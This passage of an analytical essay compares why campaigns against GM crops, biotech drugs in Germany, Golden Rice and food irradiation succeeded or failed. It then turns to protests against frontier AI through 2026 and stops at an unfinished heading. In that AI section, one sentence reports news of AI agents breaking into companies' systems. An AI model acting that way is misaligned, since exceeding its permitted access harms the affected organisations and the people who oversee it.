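Monsanto (2004) attributed the decision to shelve GM wheat to a review of its research spending and to talks with the wheat industry. In The Western Producer's *Monsanto shelves GM wheat* (2004), an executive called it a business decision and blamed a fall of nearly 25 per cent in the area of North American spring wheat since 1997. Down To Earth's *Rounded up* adds that wheat took up only $5 million of Monsanto's $500 million research budget. The company was therefore giving up little, which makes the decision a less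 impressive victory. But while a shrinking market gives a company a reason to spend less on a crop, it doesn't explain why the farmers who were meant to buy the seed lobbied against it. They did so because foreign customers refused to buy GM wheat.

Maize and soybeans show why exports mattered so much. Before 1997 Europe bought about 4 per cent of America's maize exports, worth some $300 million a year. American traders mixed maize from many farms, and some of it was of GM types that the EU had not approved, so they largely stopped shipping whole maize there. Spain, which had been one of the two biggest European buyers, bought less than a tenth as much American maize in 1998–99 as it had the year before. American farmers kept planting GM maize because they had plenty of other customers.

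Soybean growers were more careful. The EU had approved the main GM soybean before approvals stopped, so growers could keep selling it there. But Europe still took 11.7 per cent of American soybean exports in 2004, and the industry was reluctant to introduce new GM types until the EU approved them too. American soybean exports to Europe fell from 9.8 million tons in 1995 to 3.6 million in 2004, but the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology thinks cheaper Brazilian beans are the more likely reason.

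Maize, soybeans and wheat involved much the same American farmers, regulators and public, but growers stood to lose more on some of these crops than on others if foreign buyers refused them. The industry was more cautious where growers had more to lose. This supports the supply-chain explanation, and it means that European opposition had some effect on what American farmers planted, although American regulators took no notice of it. The effect was limited, however. In the spring of 2000 American farmers said in surveys that they would plant millions fewer acres of GM maize, soybeans and cotton, but by 2004 most of their soybeans and cotton and nearly half of their maize were GM.

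### German drug companies in the 1980s

In *From Streets to Suites*, Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009) asked why some German drug companies did badly with biotechnology, here meaning the use of genetically engineered bacteria or cells to make drugs such as insulin. Hoechst and Bayer were among the pioneers, and in the early 1980s Germans applied for more biotechnology patents per head than Americans did. Ten years later, a $37 million Hoechst plant in Frankfurt stood idle, and both companies had moved much of the work abroad.

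In between, Germany had an intense protest movement against genetic engineering. Environmentalists compared it to nuclear power, and church, feminist and disability groups compared it to Nazi eugenics. The Green Party entered the national parliament in 1983 and took up the cause.

Weber and colleagues studied Hoechst, Bayer, BASF, Schering, Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim, which together made up about 80 per cent of the research-intensive part of the industry. They read 295 newspaper articles, along with company reports, some internal documents and activists' newsletters, and watched nine hours of television footage. They also interviewed 18 executives, scientists, activists and lobbyists who had taken part in the events. They focused mainly on 1980 to 1990, before a federal law on genetic engineering took effect in 1991, hoping to see how protest affected companies directly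 rather than through a new law.

Weber and colleagues found that protest affected some companies in two ways, even though the usual explanations for a company giving way did not apply. Nobody organised a successful boycott, and patients accepted genetically engineered drugs made abroad. Large shareholders voted down the activists' resolutions. Labour leaders saw the protesters as a threat to jobs, and executives rejected the protesters' arguments in private and in public.

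The protests worked partly by weakening the people inside a company who wanted to invest in biotechnology. An executive who championed it risked looking besieged and distracted, and had less influence left for other projects. Scientists became reluctant too. A former head of research said that some did not tell their children what they worked on, because the children's teachers would criticise it. Rivals inside the company could use the protesters' arguments without believing them. Chemists whose skills the new methods threatened now had an ethical objection to cite, and so did managers of chemical divisions who wanted the money for their own work.

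Protest also made the investment riskier. Activists handed residents ready-made objection forms, demanded hearings and went to court. Boehringer Mannheim got permission within a few months to expand its plant in Bavaria, but Hoechst waited four years or more in Frankfurt. One executive told the interviewers that, as a rule of thumb, overspending a drug's development budget by 50 per cent cuts its total return by 10 per cent, while launching it a year late cuts the return by 30 per cent.

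The same risk mattered more to some companies than to others. Hoechst, Bayer and BASF also made chemicals, so their boards compared a biotechnology plant with everything else they could build. A former Hoechst executive recalled people asking why they should wait perhaps ten years for biotechnology to pay when a chemical product would pay in two or three. The two Boehringer companies concentrated on drugs and thought biotechnology was their industry's future. They compared one biotechnology project with another, and protest did not change the ranking much. They were also based in conservative areas with few activists.

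| Company | Local protest | Board members with a medical, pharmaceutical or biochemical background, 1985–89 | Success with biotechnology drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoechst | Strong | 17% | Low, after an early start |
| Bayer | Strong | 9% | Low, after an early start |
| Schering | Strong | 32% | High, in the 1990s |
| BASF | Moderate | 8% | Low |
| Boehringer Mannheim | Weak | 49% | High |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | Weak | 65% | High |

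In 1988 Hoechst's board decided to make its future biotechnology investments outside Germany, to avoid delays and bad publicity. Bayer set up production in California that year, and BASF chose Boston for its main research centre. Weber and colleagues argue that these moves did lasting damage, because they separated the biotechnologists from headquarters and from the people who knew how to bring a drug to market. Bayer spread the work over several American units that had little experience of working together. When a clearer law arrived, Bayer's chief executive said it was "illusory" to hope that the research would return to Germany.

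Hoechst's decision comes close to what Collier calls a smoking gun, since the board acted at the time and for the reason we would expect if protest influenced it. The evidence that protest caused the difference between the companies is weaker. The companies that faced strong protest were mostly also chemicals companies, so the table can't show which factor did the harm. A chemicals group might have neglected biotechnology even in a country without protesters. BASF's managers saw no need for major investment even in the early 1980s, before the movement had grown.

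Schering is the most useful company to compare because its structure changed while local opposition continued. It was based in Berlin, a centre of the protest, and in the late 1980s it mostly kept out of commercial biotechnology. After new managers took over in 1989, it began selling its chemicals businesses, bought two American biotechnology companies and went on to do well. This suggests that the company's structure mattered at least as much as the strength of the protest. But this is a single case, and Schering avoided the protest partly by buying companies in America and using another firm's plant to make its drug.

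A further doubt comes from an appendix to the study, which compares the German companies with 14 large American ones, controlling for sales, patents and alliances. Boehringer Mannheim, Boehringer Ingelheim and Schering were more likely than the Americans to launch biotechnology drugs, while Hoechst and Bayer were about as likely. If protest had crippled Hoechst and Bayer, they should have been less likely to do so than the Americans. The estimates are too imprecise to rule that out, but they fit equally well with three German companies having done unusually well and the others being ordinary.

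The study also can't entirely rule out the influence of government. In 1985 the Greens joined the government of Hesse, Hoechst's home state, and their environment minister, Joschka Fischer, revoked and blocked the company's permits until a later government restored them. Some lower courts ruled that nobody could approve such plants without a specific law. So the uncertainty that drove Hoechst abroad came partly from officials and judges. Because the interviews took place long after the events, managers may also have found it convenient to blame protesters for their own bad decisions.

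Even so, the study identifies an effect that researchers would miss if they looked only for boycotts and laws. The activists persuaded hardly anyone in the companies and disliked the law that Parliament eventually passed, but they made it harder for their opponents inside Hoechst and Bayer to win an argument about money. The main result was that the work moved elsewhere, while Germans went on using the drugs.

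### Golden Rice in the Philippines

Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its developers hope to reduce vitamin A deficiency, which is common among poor people who eat mostly rice. In July 2021 the Philippine government gave PhilRice, its rice research institute, a permit to grow the rice commercially. Unlike Monsanto's soybean, Golden Rice came from a public body and promised a benefit to the people who would eat it.

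In October 2022 the South-East Asian branch of Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers, scientists and non-governmental organisations, asked the Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, Inquirer reports. The writ protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment, and the court issued it in April 2023. A year later the Court of Appeals revoked the permit and also stopped work on an insect-resistant aubergine. It cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects on the environment, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025), though scientists can rarely offer such certainty about anything new.

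PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025 and appears not to have ruled since. The ban was still in force that December. Government projects to support the two crops have stopped.

The government had approved Golden Rice, and it lost its permit only because of the campaigners' lawsuit, so their role is unusually clear. The effect on people's health is much harder to judge, because the rice was legal for less than three years, too short to show how many farmers would have grown it or how many families would have chosen to eat it.

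The ruling did not stop GM crops in general. Philippine farmers had 741,000 hectares of GM maize in early 2025, up from about 11,000 some two decades earlier. In April 2026 regulators approved a different GM rice, enriched with iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). MASIPAG objected to that rice too, saying the safeguards were weak, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026). Campaigners will probably need another lawsuit to stop it.

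Supporters of GM crops have also recognised how much depends on the judges. In autumn 2026, ISAAA ran a biotechnology workshop for judges with the industry group CropLife Philippines. Members of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals attended. ISAAA had held an earlier workshop with Bayer.

### The cases side by side

The table below lists four conditions that might explain why a technology was held back. "Vulnerable buyers" are companies that could lose customers by handling the product and could easily do without it. "Weak demand" means few farmers, companies or consumers badly wanted the product.

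| Case | Vulnerable buyers | A venue where few can block | Moral framing | Weak demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM cultivation in Europe | Partly: food makers refuse GM crops, feed mills accept them | Yes | Strong | Partly: few farmers pressed for the seed | Almost none since 1998 |
| GM ingredients in own-brand food in Europe | Yes | No: the EU had approved the soybean | Strong | Yes | Stores removed them by about 2000 |
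| GM animal feed in Europe | Few: meat needs no GM label | On paper, but the Commission approves imports | Strong, but less often about feed | No | Barely restricted |
| GM crops in the United States | Few, except for potatoes and wheat | No | Weak | No, for most crops | Widespread, but buyers stopped potatoes and wheat |
| Irradiated food | Yes | Partly: in the EU, but not in the United States | Weak: mostly health and hygiene | Yes | Legal but scarce |
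| Reproductive cloning | None | No: legislatures passed bans by majority | Very strong | Yes | Many national bans, no verified birth |

Moral objections can't be enough on their own for a campaign to succeed. Europeans objected to the same genetically modified soybean in both biscuits and pig feed, but companies stopped using it only in biscuits. A campaign doesn't always need moral objections either, since the opponents of irradiation talked mainly about health and hygiene.

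Campaigns can sometimes succeed even where no minority has the power to block a decision. European supermarkets dropped a genetically modified soybean that was already legal, and McDonald's did the same with a potato. Where a minority can block a decision, a campaign may still fail if someone can override the minority and has a reason to, as the European Commission does with GM feed.

Governments can restrict a technology even when it has no vulnerable buyers, as they did when they banned human cloning before anyone was selling it. It is unclear whether vulnerable buyers are enough on their own, because demand was also weak in the cases where they were plainly present, own-brand food and irradiated food.

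Weak demand is the only condition in the table that may be necessary for holding a technology back. It was present, at least in part, in all four cases where a technology was held back, and absent in the two where it spread. But campaigners can also cause weak demand, so they may be able to win even when people want the product at first. European spice companies had used irradiation until they had to print it on the label. American potato growers were planting more NewLeaf every year until their customers refused it. European farmers have little reason to ask for genetically modified seed if they doubt that anyone will buy the harvest.

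More cases would help, because four conditions that can each be present or absent combine in sixteen ways, and the table has only six cases. The cases also aren't independent. Three concern the same European public in the same years, and American wheat growers gave up partly because of what European shoppers thought. Several entries are judgement calls. If the entry for European farmers' demand for GM seed were "no" instead of "partly", weak demand would no longer look necessary. Somebody objected to the technology in every case, so the table can't show what would have happened without objections.

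To separate the effect of weak demand from that of other factors, we would need a case where protest stopped a product that people badly wanted. German biotechnology drugs are the closest example, since patients wanted them and the companies expected to profit. Protest helped drive much of their development out of Germany, but the companies continued it elsewhere, including in France and the United States.

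## Surveys, media studies and experiments on public framing

Campaigners described GM food as a danger to health, an offence against nature and a bid by American companies to control farming. Each description is a frame, an account of what kind of problem a technology is. If frames decided the campaigns' results, public opinion should have turned against a technology before companies and governments acted, and the technologies the public liked least should have faced the tightest restrictions. The evidence supports the first prediction better than the second.

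### What Europeans thought of GM food in the 1990s

The European Commission has measured opinion on biotechnology since 1991 in its Eurobarometer surveys. In 1999 interviewers asked 16,082 people in the fifteen EU countries whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, counted people as opponents of a use if they called it useless, risky and morally unacceptable and did not want to encourage it. Supporters were those who called it useful, morally acceptable and worth encouraging, whether or not they also saw a risk. By this measure, opposition to GM food rose from 39 per cent in 1996 to 53 per cent in 1999.

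Those percentages leave out about half the sample, who skipped a question or gave answers that fitted neither pattern. The change looks different when these people are included.

| Share of everyone asked | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported GM food | 32% | 21% |
| Opposed GM food | 20% | 24% |
| Mixed or no view on GM food | 48% | 55% |
| Supported GM crops | 46% | 30% |
| Opposed GM crops | 12% | 15% |
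| Mixed or no view on GM crops | 42% | 55% |

Support for GM food fell eleven points, while outright opposition rose only four. The campaign years seem to have made more Europeans doubtful than hostile.

Accounts of the campaign often quote steeper rises in opposition for single countries, from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Gaskell's 1999 figures are the same for France and Greece and slightly higher for Britain, at 53 per cent, but the article gives no country figures for 1996. Its percentages again cover only people with a clear view, so the Greek figure does not mean that 81 per cent of all Greeks opposed GM food.

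Greece is still the best evidence that a campaign changed opinion. Greeks ranked fifth of the fifteen nations in support for biotechnology in 1996 and last by 1999. Gaskell suggests the reason may be an intensive national campaign that led supermarkets to boycott GM food. Germans rose from second-last to the middle while their government was promoting the industry.

Governments' positions broadly matched public opinion on GM food. In the five countries that promised in June 1999 to block new approvals, an average of 66 per cent of people with a clear view opposed GM food. The average was 48 per cent in the six countries that signed a milder statement and 43 per cent in the four that signed neither. Ministers may have been responding to voters, but their warnings may also have alarmed voters.

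Shops followed public opinion less closely. Supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one in the Netherlands and by more than two to one in Spain, yet companies in both countries removed GM ingredients from most own-brand food.

The figures for crops fit least well with the idea that frames decided the outcome. In 1999 twice as many Europeans supported GM crops as opposed them, yet governments restricted planting more completely than anyone restricted GM food. Some of that support may come from the wording of the survey question, which described moving a gene from one plant to another to resist insects, whereas the maize that farmers wanted to grow carried a bacterial gene. Even so, Gaskell concluded that the public cared less about the environmental dangers some activists stressed than about food safety and the freedom to choose.

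### Opinion since 1999

Later surveys asked different questions, so they show only the general direction of opinion. In 2003, just after a national debate on GM crops, the polling firm MORI found that 36 per cent of the British public opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*. Eighty-five per cent thought too little was known about the long-term health effects, and 56 per cent agreed that GM crops could benefit developing countries, so many people evidently held both views.

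Across the EU in 2005, 58 per cent of people with a clear view opposed GM food and 42 per cent supported it, according to Times Higher Education's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*. By 2010, opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one, and supporters were not a majority in any country, according to the science news site Nanowerk. A different way of counting may explain part of the increase in opposition to GM food, but there is no sign that Europeans were becoming more supportive of it.

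Europeans seem to worry less about GM food than about many other food issues. In spring 2025, interviewers spoke to 26,370 people in the 27 EU countries, according to EFSA's *2025 Eurobarometer on Food Safety in the EU* (2025). Asked to say in their own words what concerned them about food, 6 per cent mentioned GMOs or biotechnology, according to Eurobarometer's *Food safety* (2025). Respondents then chose up to five concerns from the topics they had heard of. A quarter chose GM ingredients, which ranked ninth of fifteen, behind topics such as pesticide residues (39 per cent) and microplastics (33 per cent). Bulgaria was the only country where GM ingredients ranked first.

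Even fewer people worried about gene editing. Only 37 per cent had heard of new biotechnology such as genome editing in food production, and 9 per cent chose it as a concern. Low awareness explains part of the gap, but among people who had heard of each technology, roughly a quarter were concerned about gene editing and about four in ten about GM ingredients. Low public concern may have made it easier for the EU to relax its rules on gene-edited plants a year later, though the restrictions on older GM crops survived without high concern.

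### Whether the news led opinion

Newspapers settled on a frame for cloning within days of the announcement of Dolly the sheep. Gaskell's research group, which compared coverage across Europe, found that one British headline initially described Dolly as a world first. A day later the press was using phrases such as "Hitler's dream", and within three days coverage had moved from sheep to eugenics and designer babies. The group found no article that imagined cloning an Einstein. Like governments' first reactions, this framing emerged too quickly for campaigners to have organised it.

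In the 1999 survey, however, more people supported than opposed cloning human cells or tissues to replace a patient's diseased ones (38 per cent against 10 per cent). The question did not mention the use of embryos, which was the main objection to research cloning, so support for the real procedure was probably lower. Still, the result suggests that patients' groups also had a frame that many people found persuasive.

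Public confidence in biotechnology began to fall before the controversy over GM food. The share of Europeans who expected biotechnology to improve their lives fell steadily through the 1990s to a low of 41 per cent in 1999, according to CORDIS's *Europeans becoming more optimistic about biotechnology, survey finds*. GM soy did not reach Europe until 1996, so neither the soy nor the reporting about it can have started the decline. By 2005 optimism about biotechnology in general, including medicine, had returned to about its 1991 level, but opposition to GM food persisted.

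Coverage can still make an existing worry much stronger for a time. *The Media and Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer, Miles and Marsh, 2002) used British survey data from before, during and after the burst of reporting in spring 1999. People thought GM food was riskier while coverage was heavy and less risky again once it subsided. Their belief in its benefits fell and did not recover.

The big British supermarkets made their decisions during that burst and kept to them after the alarm had eased. A campaign may therefore need public attention only briefly if the companies it targets find it hard to reverse themselves. People in Gaskell's British focus groups took the withdrawals as confirmation that the foods were unsafe, and a common reaction was "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us," though the stores had acted mainly to protect their competitive position.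 By 1999 opinion, coverage and company decisions were reinforcing one another, and national surveys three years apart are too infrequent to separate their effects.

### Moral refusal or fear of harm

People may oppose GM food because they think it is dangerous, in which case good evidence of safety should reassure them, or because they think it is wrong whatever its effects. A 2003 French study favoured the first explanation, attributing Europeans' opposition to fears about food safety and growing distrust of agribusiness, according to Times Higher Education's *Getting to the root of European opposition to GMOs* (2003).

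For *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin surveyed a representative sample of Americans. Sixty-four per cent opposed genetic modification, and 71 per cent of those opponents agreed that it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". The researchers called this group absolutists and found that they were more easily disgusted than other opponents.

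*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reports a later survey of 1,599 people in France, Germany and the United States. Among opponents, 93 per cent in France, 87 per cent in Germany and 81 per cent in the United States were absolutists, who were also more willing than other opponents to take part in activism. Charts from an earlier talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019), show that absolutists made up 85 per cent of all respondents in France, 73 per cent in Germany and 53 per cent in the United States.

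The figure of 85 per cent for France probably overstates how many people have an unshakeable moral conviction about plant breeding, because the question also covered genetically engineered animals and offered few ways to express a mild or uncertain view. In the Eurobarometer surveys, which used several separate questions, about half of Europeans had no consistent position.

Gray and Schein (2016) raise a deeper objection in *No Absolutism Here*. Most people would say that child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits, but they say so because it harms children, and they cannot seriously imagine a version that doesn't. Someone who believes that GM food causes cancer may likewise reject the idea of harmless GM food, and the survey would record this as indifference to harm.

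Gray and Schein reanalysed the data from the first American study to see which beliefs predicted support for strict regulation. Among the 366 absolutists, perceived risk was a strong predictor, with a coefficient of 0.56, while disgust had a coefficient of 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Perceived risk predicted the absolutists' answers better than it predicted other people's (0.41), which counts against the view that absolutists ignore harm. But a correlation can't show which came first, and people may come to believe GM food is dangerous because they find it repugnant.

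The 2019 talk also reported an experiment in which researchers challenged opponents' views with different arguments, some about safety and others about morality, naturalness or "playing God". The measured change in attitude ranged from 9 to 31 per cent depending on the argument, and the researchers concluded that opponents respond specifically to moral arguments. If so, framing matters to companies defending a technology as well as to campaigners. The result also suggests that many self-described absolutists can be persuaded.

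People could think GM food unnatural and still support it. In the 1999 Eurobarometer, 57 per cent of those who supported GM food and saw no risk in it agreed that it was "fundamentally unnatural". Unlike opponents, they believed it was useful. Europeans also accepted GM medicines while recognising a risk, because they saw a use for them. Campaigners' frames would probably have worked less well against a GM food with an obvious benefit to shoppers.

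### Irradiation: acceptance up, use down

Surveys suggest that acceptance of irradiated food grew between 1992 and 2024, although companies in Europe were cutting the tonnage they irradiated for much of that time. A review of 27 studies, covering 24,474 people in 15 countries, found that acceptance rose from 33 to 67 per cent over the period, according to Food Safety News' *Review reveals growing support for food irradiation* (2025). The share who refused to buy irradiated food fell from 19 to 16 per cent.

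The rise is less certain than it looks. The 27 studies span three decades, so the figures for the first and last years must come from very few of them, and those few surveyed different people in different countries. Where a study gave several acceptance rates, the reviewers took the highest, which was often recorded after participants had heard about irradiation's benefits. Many studies also used students or other volunteers who were easy to recruit. Average acceptance across all the studies was 54 per cent, and 36 per cent of participants did not intend to buy irradiated food.

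The review also has little data on Europe. About half of its participants were American, and its samples from Italy, Poland and Portugal total only about 1,600 people. It has no samples from Belgium or France, where much of the EU's irradiated food is treated or eaten.

But even a real rise in European acceptance might not have stopped the decline, because shoppers rarely got to choose. Manufacturers stopped using irradiated spices once they had to declare them, so shoppers who would have bought the irradiated version never saw it. For acceptance to bring irradiation back, a company would have to expect enough extra sales to cover the treatment and the risk of a bad headline, and customers who merely don't mind irradiation give it no reason to expect them.

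Acceptance of irradiated food does not reliably predict willingness to buy it either. Across the studies in the review, the share of people who accepted it had almost no correlation with the share who intended not to buy it (0.08, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Some people think irradiated food should be on sale but prefer something cheaper or more familiar.

### Vermont's GM label

In July 2016 the US state of Vermont began requiring labels on food with GM ingredients. A federal law overrode the requirement within weeks, though labelled packets stayed on the shelves for months. Three groups of economists used this episode to study how real labels affect opinions, purchases and food companies' decisions.

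*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) found that Vermont's labels reduced opposition to the food by 19 per cent, perhaps because a label gives people a sense of control. The study combined 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the United States, collected in three rounds before the labels appeared and two after. It compared the change in Vermont with the change elsewhere (a difference-in-differences design).

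That estimate depends heavily on the adjustment for trends. Without it, the fall is about 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or between 7 and 8 per cent. The timing of the surveys matters too. Average opposition in Vermont was 3.74 in March 2014, rose to 4.01 in March 2016, just before the law took effect, and was back at 3.72 in March 2017. In the rest of the country the score was 3.19 in both March 2014 and March 2017. So the labels may have reduced opposition, or a temporary peak may have passed. The questions also differed, since Vermonters said whether they opposed GMOs while other Americans said whether they were worried about a health hazard. The data are good evidence against the claim that labels cause panic, but weaker evidence that labels reassure people.

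*GMO and non-GMO labeling effects* (Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues, 2023) looked at what people bought and found that the compulsory GMO label had no effect on demand. But sales of products labelled "non-GMO" had already risen while legislators were debating the label, and they also rose in states that debated a law but never introduced one. Differences in awareness linked to these debates explained 36 per cent of new purchases of non-GMO products. The public debate changed behaviour more than the compulsory label did, though the label might have had more effect if wary shoppers had not already had voluntary "non-GMO" labels.

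Food companies reacted much more strongly than shoppers, as *Impacts of Mandatory GE Food Labeling* (Carter and Schaefer, 2018) found in the sugar market. Nearly all American beet sugar comes from GM plants and no cane sugar does, although the two are chemically identical once refined. Between 2008 and 2015, their prices never differed by more than two cents a pound. In late 2015 and early 2016, as the Vermont law approached, companies including General Mills, Hershey and Kellogg's announced they would switch to cane. The gap then widened to as much as 7.9 cents.

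Carter and Schaefer used statistical tests to find when the old relationship between beet and cane sugar prices broke down, and the most likely dates were May and July 2016. They estimated that the law, which required a label in one of the smallest states, lowered the price of beet sugar by about 13 per cent and raised the price of cane sugar by about 1 per cent. It cost beet processors roughly $400 million in a year.

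Fear of the law, rather than of shoppers, explains some of this. Vermont could fine a company $1,000 a day for each wrongly labelled product, and customers could sue without showing harm. A manufacturer that supplied several states from one factory might find it simplest to change the recipe everywhere. But companies could also have avoided the penalties by printing the label, and several chose to change their sugar instead.

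Carter and Schaefer also explain why companies seldom return to GM ingredients. Doing so would save little, could attract protest and might look like a drop in quality. This probably helps explain why European supermarkets kept their non-GM policies for own-brand food after public alarm had faded. The British stores that gave up non-GM animal feed, by contrast, stood to save a lot of money.

### Why people's answers and purchases differ

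Opposition also shrinks when people have to spend money. In *Do Consumers Really Refuse to Buy Genetically Modified Food?*, Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2004) had French consumers bid real money for foods and told them which ones contained GM ingredients. Thirty-five per cent would not buy the GM products at any price, 42 per cent would buy them if they were cheap enough, and 23 per cent did not mind the GM ingredients or preferred them.

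The gap exists partly because people judge a technology by itself in a survey but a whole product in a shop. In the 2025 Eurobarometer, 60 per cent of Europeans named cost among the things that matter most when they buy food, 51 per cent named taste, and only 14 per cent named their ethics and beliefs. A survey also draws attention to something that shoppers may never notice on the back of a packet. And some people answer surveys by saying what they think the law should allow, which may differ from what they would buy.

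Some people who oppose GM food in surveys still buy it, and some who accept irradiated food in surveys don't buy it. In both cases, the opinion is often too weak to outweigh price and habit.

A supermarket could still be right to take a weak opinion seriously. If the French auction is a fair guide, about a third of customers would refuse a GM biscuit outright, and many of the rest would want a discount much bigger than the saving from using GM soy.

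### How much framing explains

Public opinion was hostile in cases that ended very differently. In a survey by Inbar and colleagues, more than half of Americans said genetic engineering should be banned whatever its benefits, yet American farmers grow more GM crops than anyone else. Within Europe, the same dislike kept GM soy out of food but not out of animal feed. A frame can restrict a technology only if someone with the power to refuse it finds refusal worthwhile, such as a supermarket protecting its reputation or a minister with a vote on approvals.

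One argument for giving framing more credit is that surveys count opponents without measuring how much they care. American opposition was widespread but quiet. European campaigners may have succeeded because their moral language moved people from vague dislike to writing letters, and the letters and headlines frightened supermarkets and ministers. This argument fits the finding that absolutists are more willing to join protests, and the quick condemnation of human cloning. It also fits the rise in non-GMO sales in American states that only debated a labelling law, where the debate changed what people bought before any official had acted.

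This is a good objection, and it probably explains why the European campaign began to win when it did. It also means that the framing explanation does not really conflict with the other two, since retailers and governments were responding to what they believed the public felt. But it does not explain why a similar level of feeling had such different effects. Greek campaigners seem to have changed opinion in their country more than campaigners anywhere else in the EU, but Greek opinion could help keep GM crops out of other countries' fields only because a minority of governments could delay approvals for all fifteen member states.

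## The record of campaigns to slow frontier AI

From 2023 to December 2026, campaigners tried to slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. They marched, fasted, signed open letters, cancelled subscriptions, fought data centres and found members of the US Congress to sponsor a ban. By the end of 2026, most Americans agreed with them that AI was developing too fast, but no law stopped a company from training a more powerful model.

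### Marches in London and San Francisco

According to Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026), two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. One of them, Joseph Miller, now directs the group, which drew about 1,000 people in November 2026.

| Date | Place | Turnout | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | 2 | No next generation of AI |
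| 28 February 2026 | London | More than 300 | Company heads publicly back a pause |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Each lab agrees to pause if the others do |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen | An end to the AI race |
| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI's office | A freeze while Congress writes rules |
| 21 November 2026 | London | About 1,000 | A treaty to pause frontier training |
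| 5 December 2026 | London | Hundreds | State controls on AI and data centres |

Organisers supplied some of these numbers, including the February count, which comes from a press release by PauseAI (2026) that called the march the largest ever to focus specifically on AI. For the March protest, Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) gives nearly 200, while Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts it between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Turnout has grown in London but not obviously in San Francisco, where most of the companies are. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people in September, and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported about the same number outside OpenAI a month later.

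The San Francisco marchers made an unusually precise demand. They wanted the head of every major lab to promise publicly to pause frontier development if every other major lab credibly did the same. Sloan (2026) joined their July march because of that wording and would have stayed away from a general protest against AI, according to *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*. A company would risk little by making the promise, since it binds nobody until everyone has made it. PauseAI says that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had already said he would support a pause in principle. No joint pause has followed.

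By autumn the campaigners were addressing governments more than companies. In August 2026 climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and trade unions launched Irreplaceable, which ran the October walkout. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists among its partners the Women's March, a nurses' union and Food & Water Watch, which had fought GM food and irradiated beef. In November French campaigners called a march from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one. According to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, they wanted Presidents Trump and Xi, who were due to meet four days later, to agree to end the AI arms race.

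### What made the protests grow

Miller told Foot that PauseAI UK had grown steadily for three years, on a curve like AI's own, until everything changed within a week in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that people in the field earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. The news was also full of reports of AI agents that had broken into companies' systems. Tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that protesters went to Downing Street on 15 September to demand stronger safeguards, citing another Anthropic researcher's estimate that the risk of human extinction within a decade was above 10 per cent.

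Campaigners did not create this surge, but they had an organisation ready for people to join. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had expected something similar. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, it argued that a shocking event mostly amplifies an existing movement, and that AI had not yet had such an event. It also thought people were too fond of their chatbots to be angry. About 1,000 people marched two months later, which suggests that most of those who signed up in September did not.

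British ministers have changed what they say about AI. On the day of the September protest, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing the technology, by which she meant the industry's own researchers rather than the protesters. On 1 December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged world leaders to agree on global safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). An American congresswoman also referred to insiders in November, when she asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to speak out before Congress acted, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). Insiders' warnings therefore seem to have influenced politicians more than the marches did, though the marches may have helped to keep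 those warnings in the news.

Britain still has no law specifically on AI, according to an October 2026 House of Commons Library report cited in CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*.

### Hunger strikes, threats and an attack

Stop AI, a San Francisco group, has used blunter language than PauseAI. Its members demonstrated outside OpenAI in July 2025 under the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!", according to its press release (Stop AI, 2025). Later that year a handful of activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike to put pressure on the labs, whereas climate activists had usually fasted to put pressure on governments. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that activists have to come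 every day and be annoying. No lab stopped work, but Trazzi went on to organise the San Francisco march of March 2026, so the fast may have helped the movement more than it affected the companies.

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat allegedly made by a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer, had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. Neither incident slowed OpenAI's work, but opponents of a mass movement had predicted this kind of trouble.

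### Open letters and public statements

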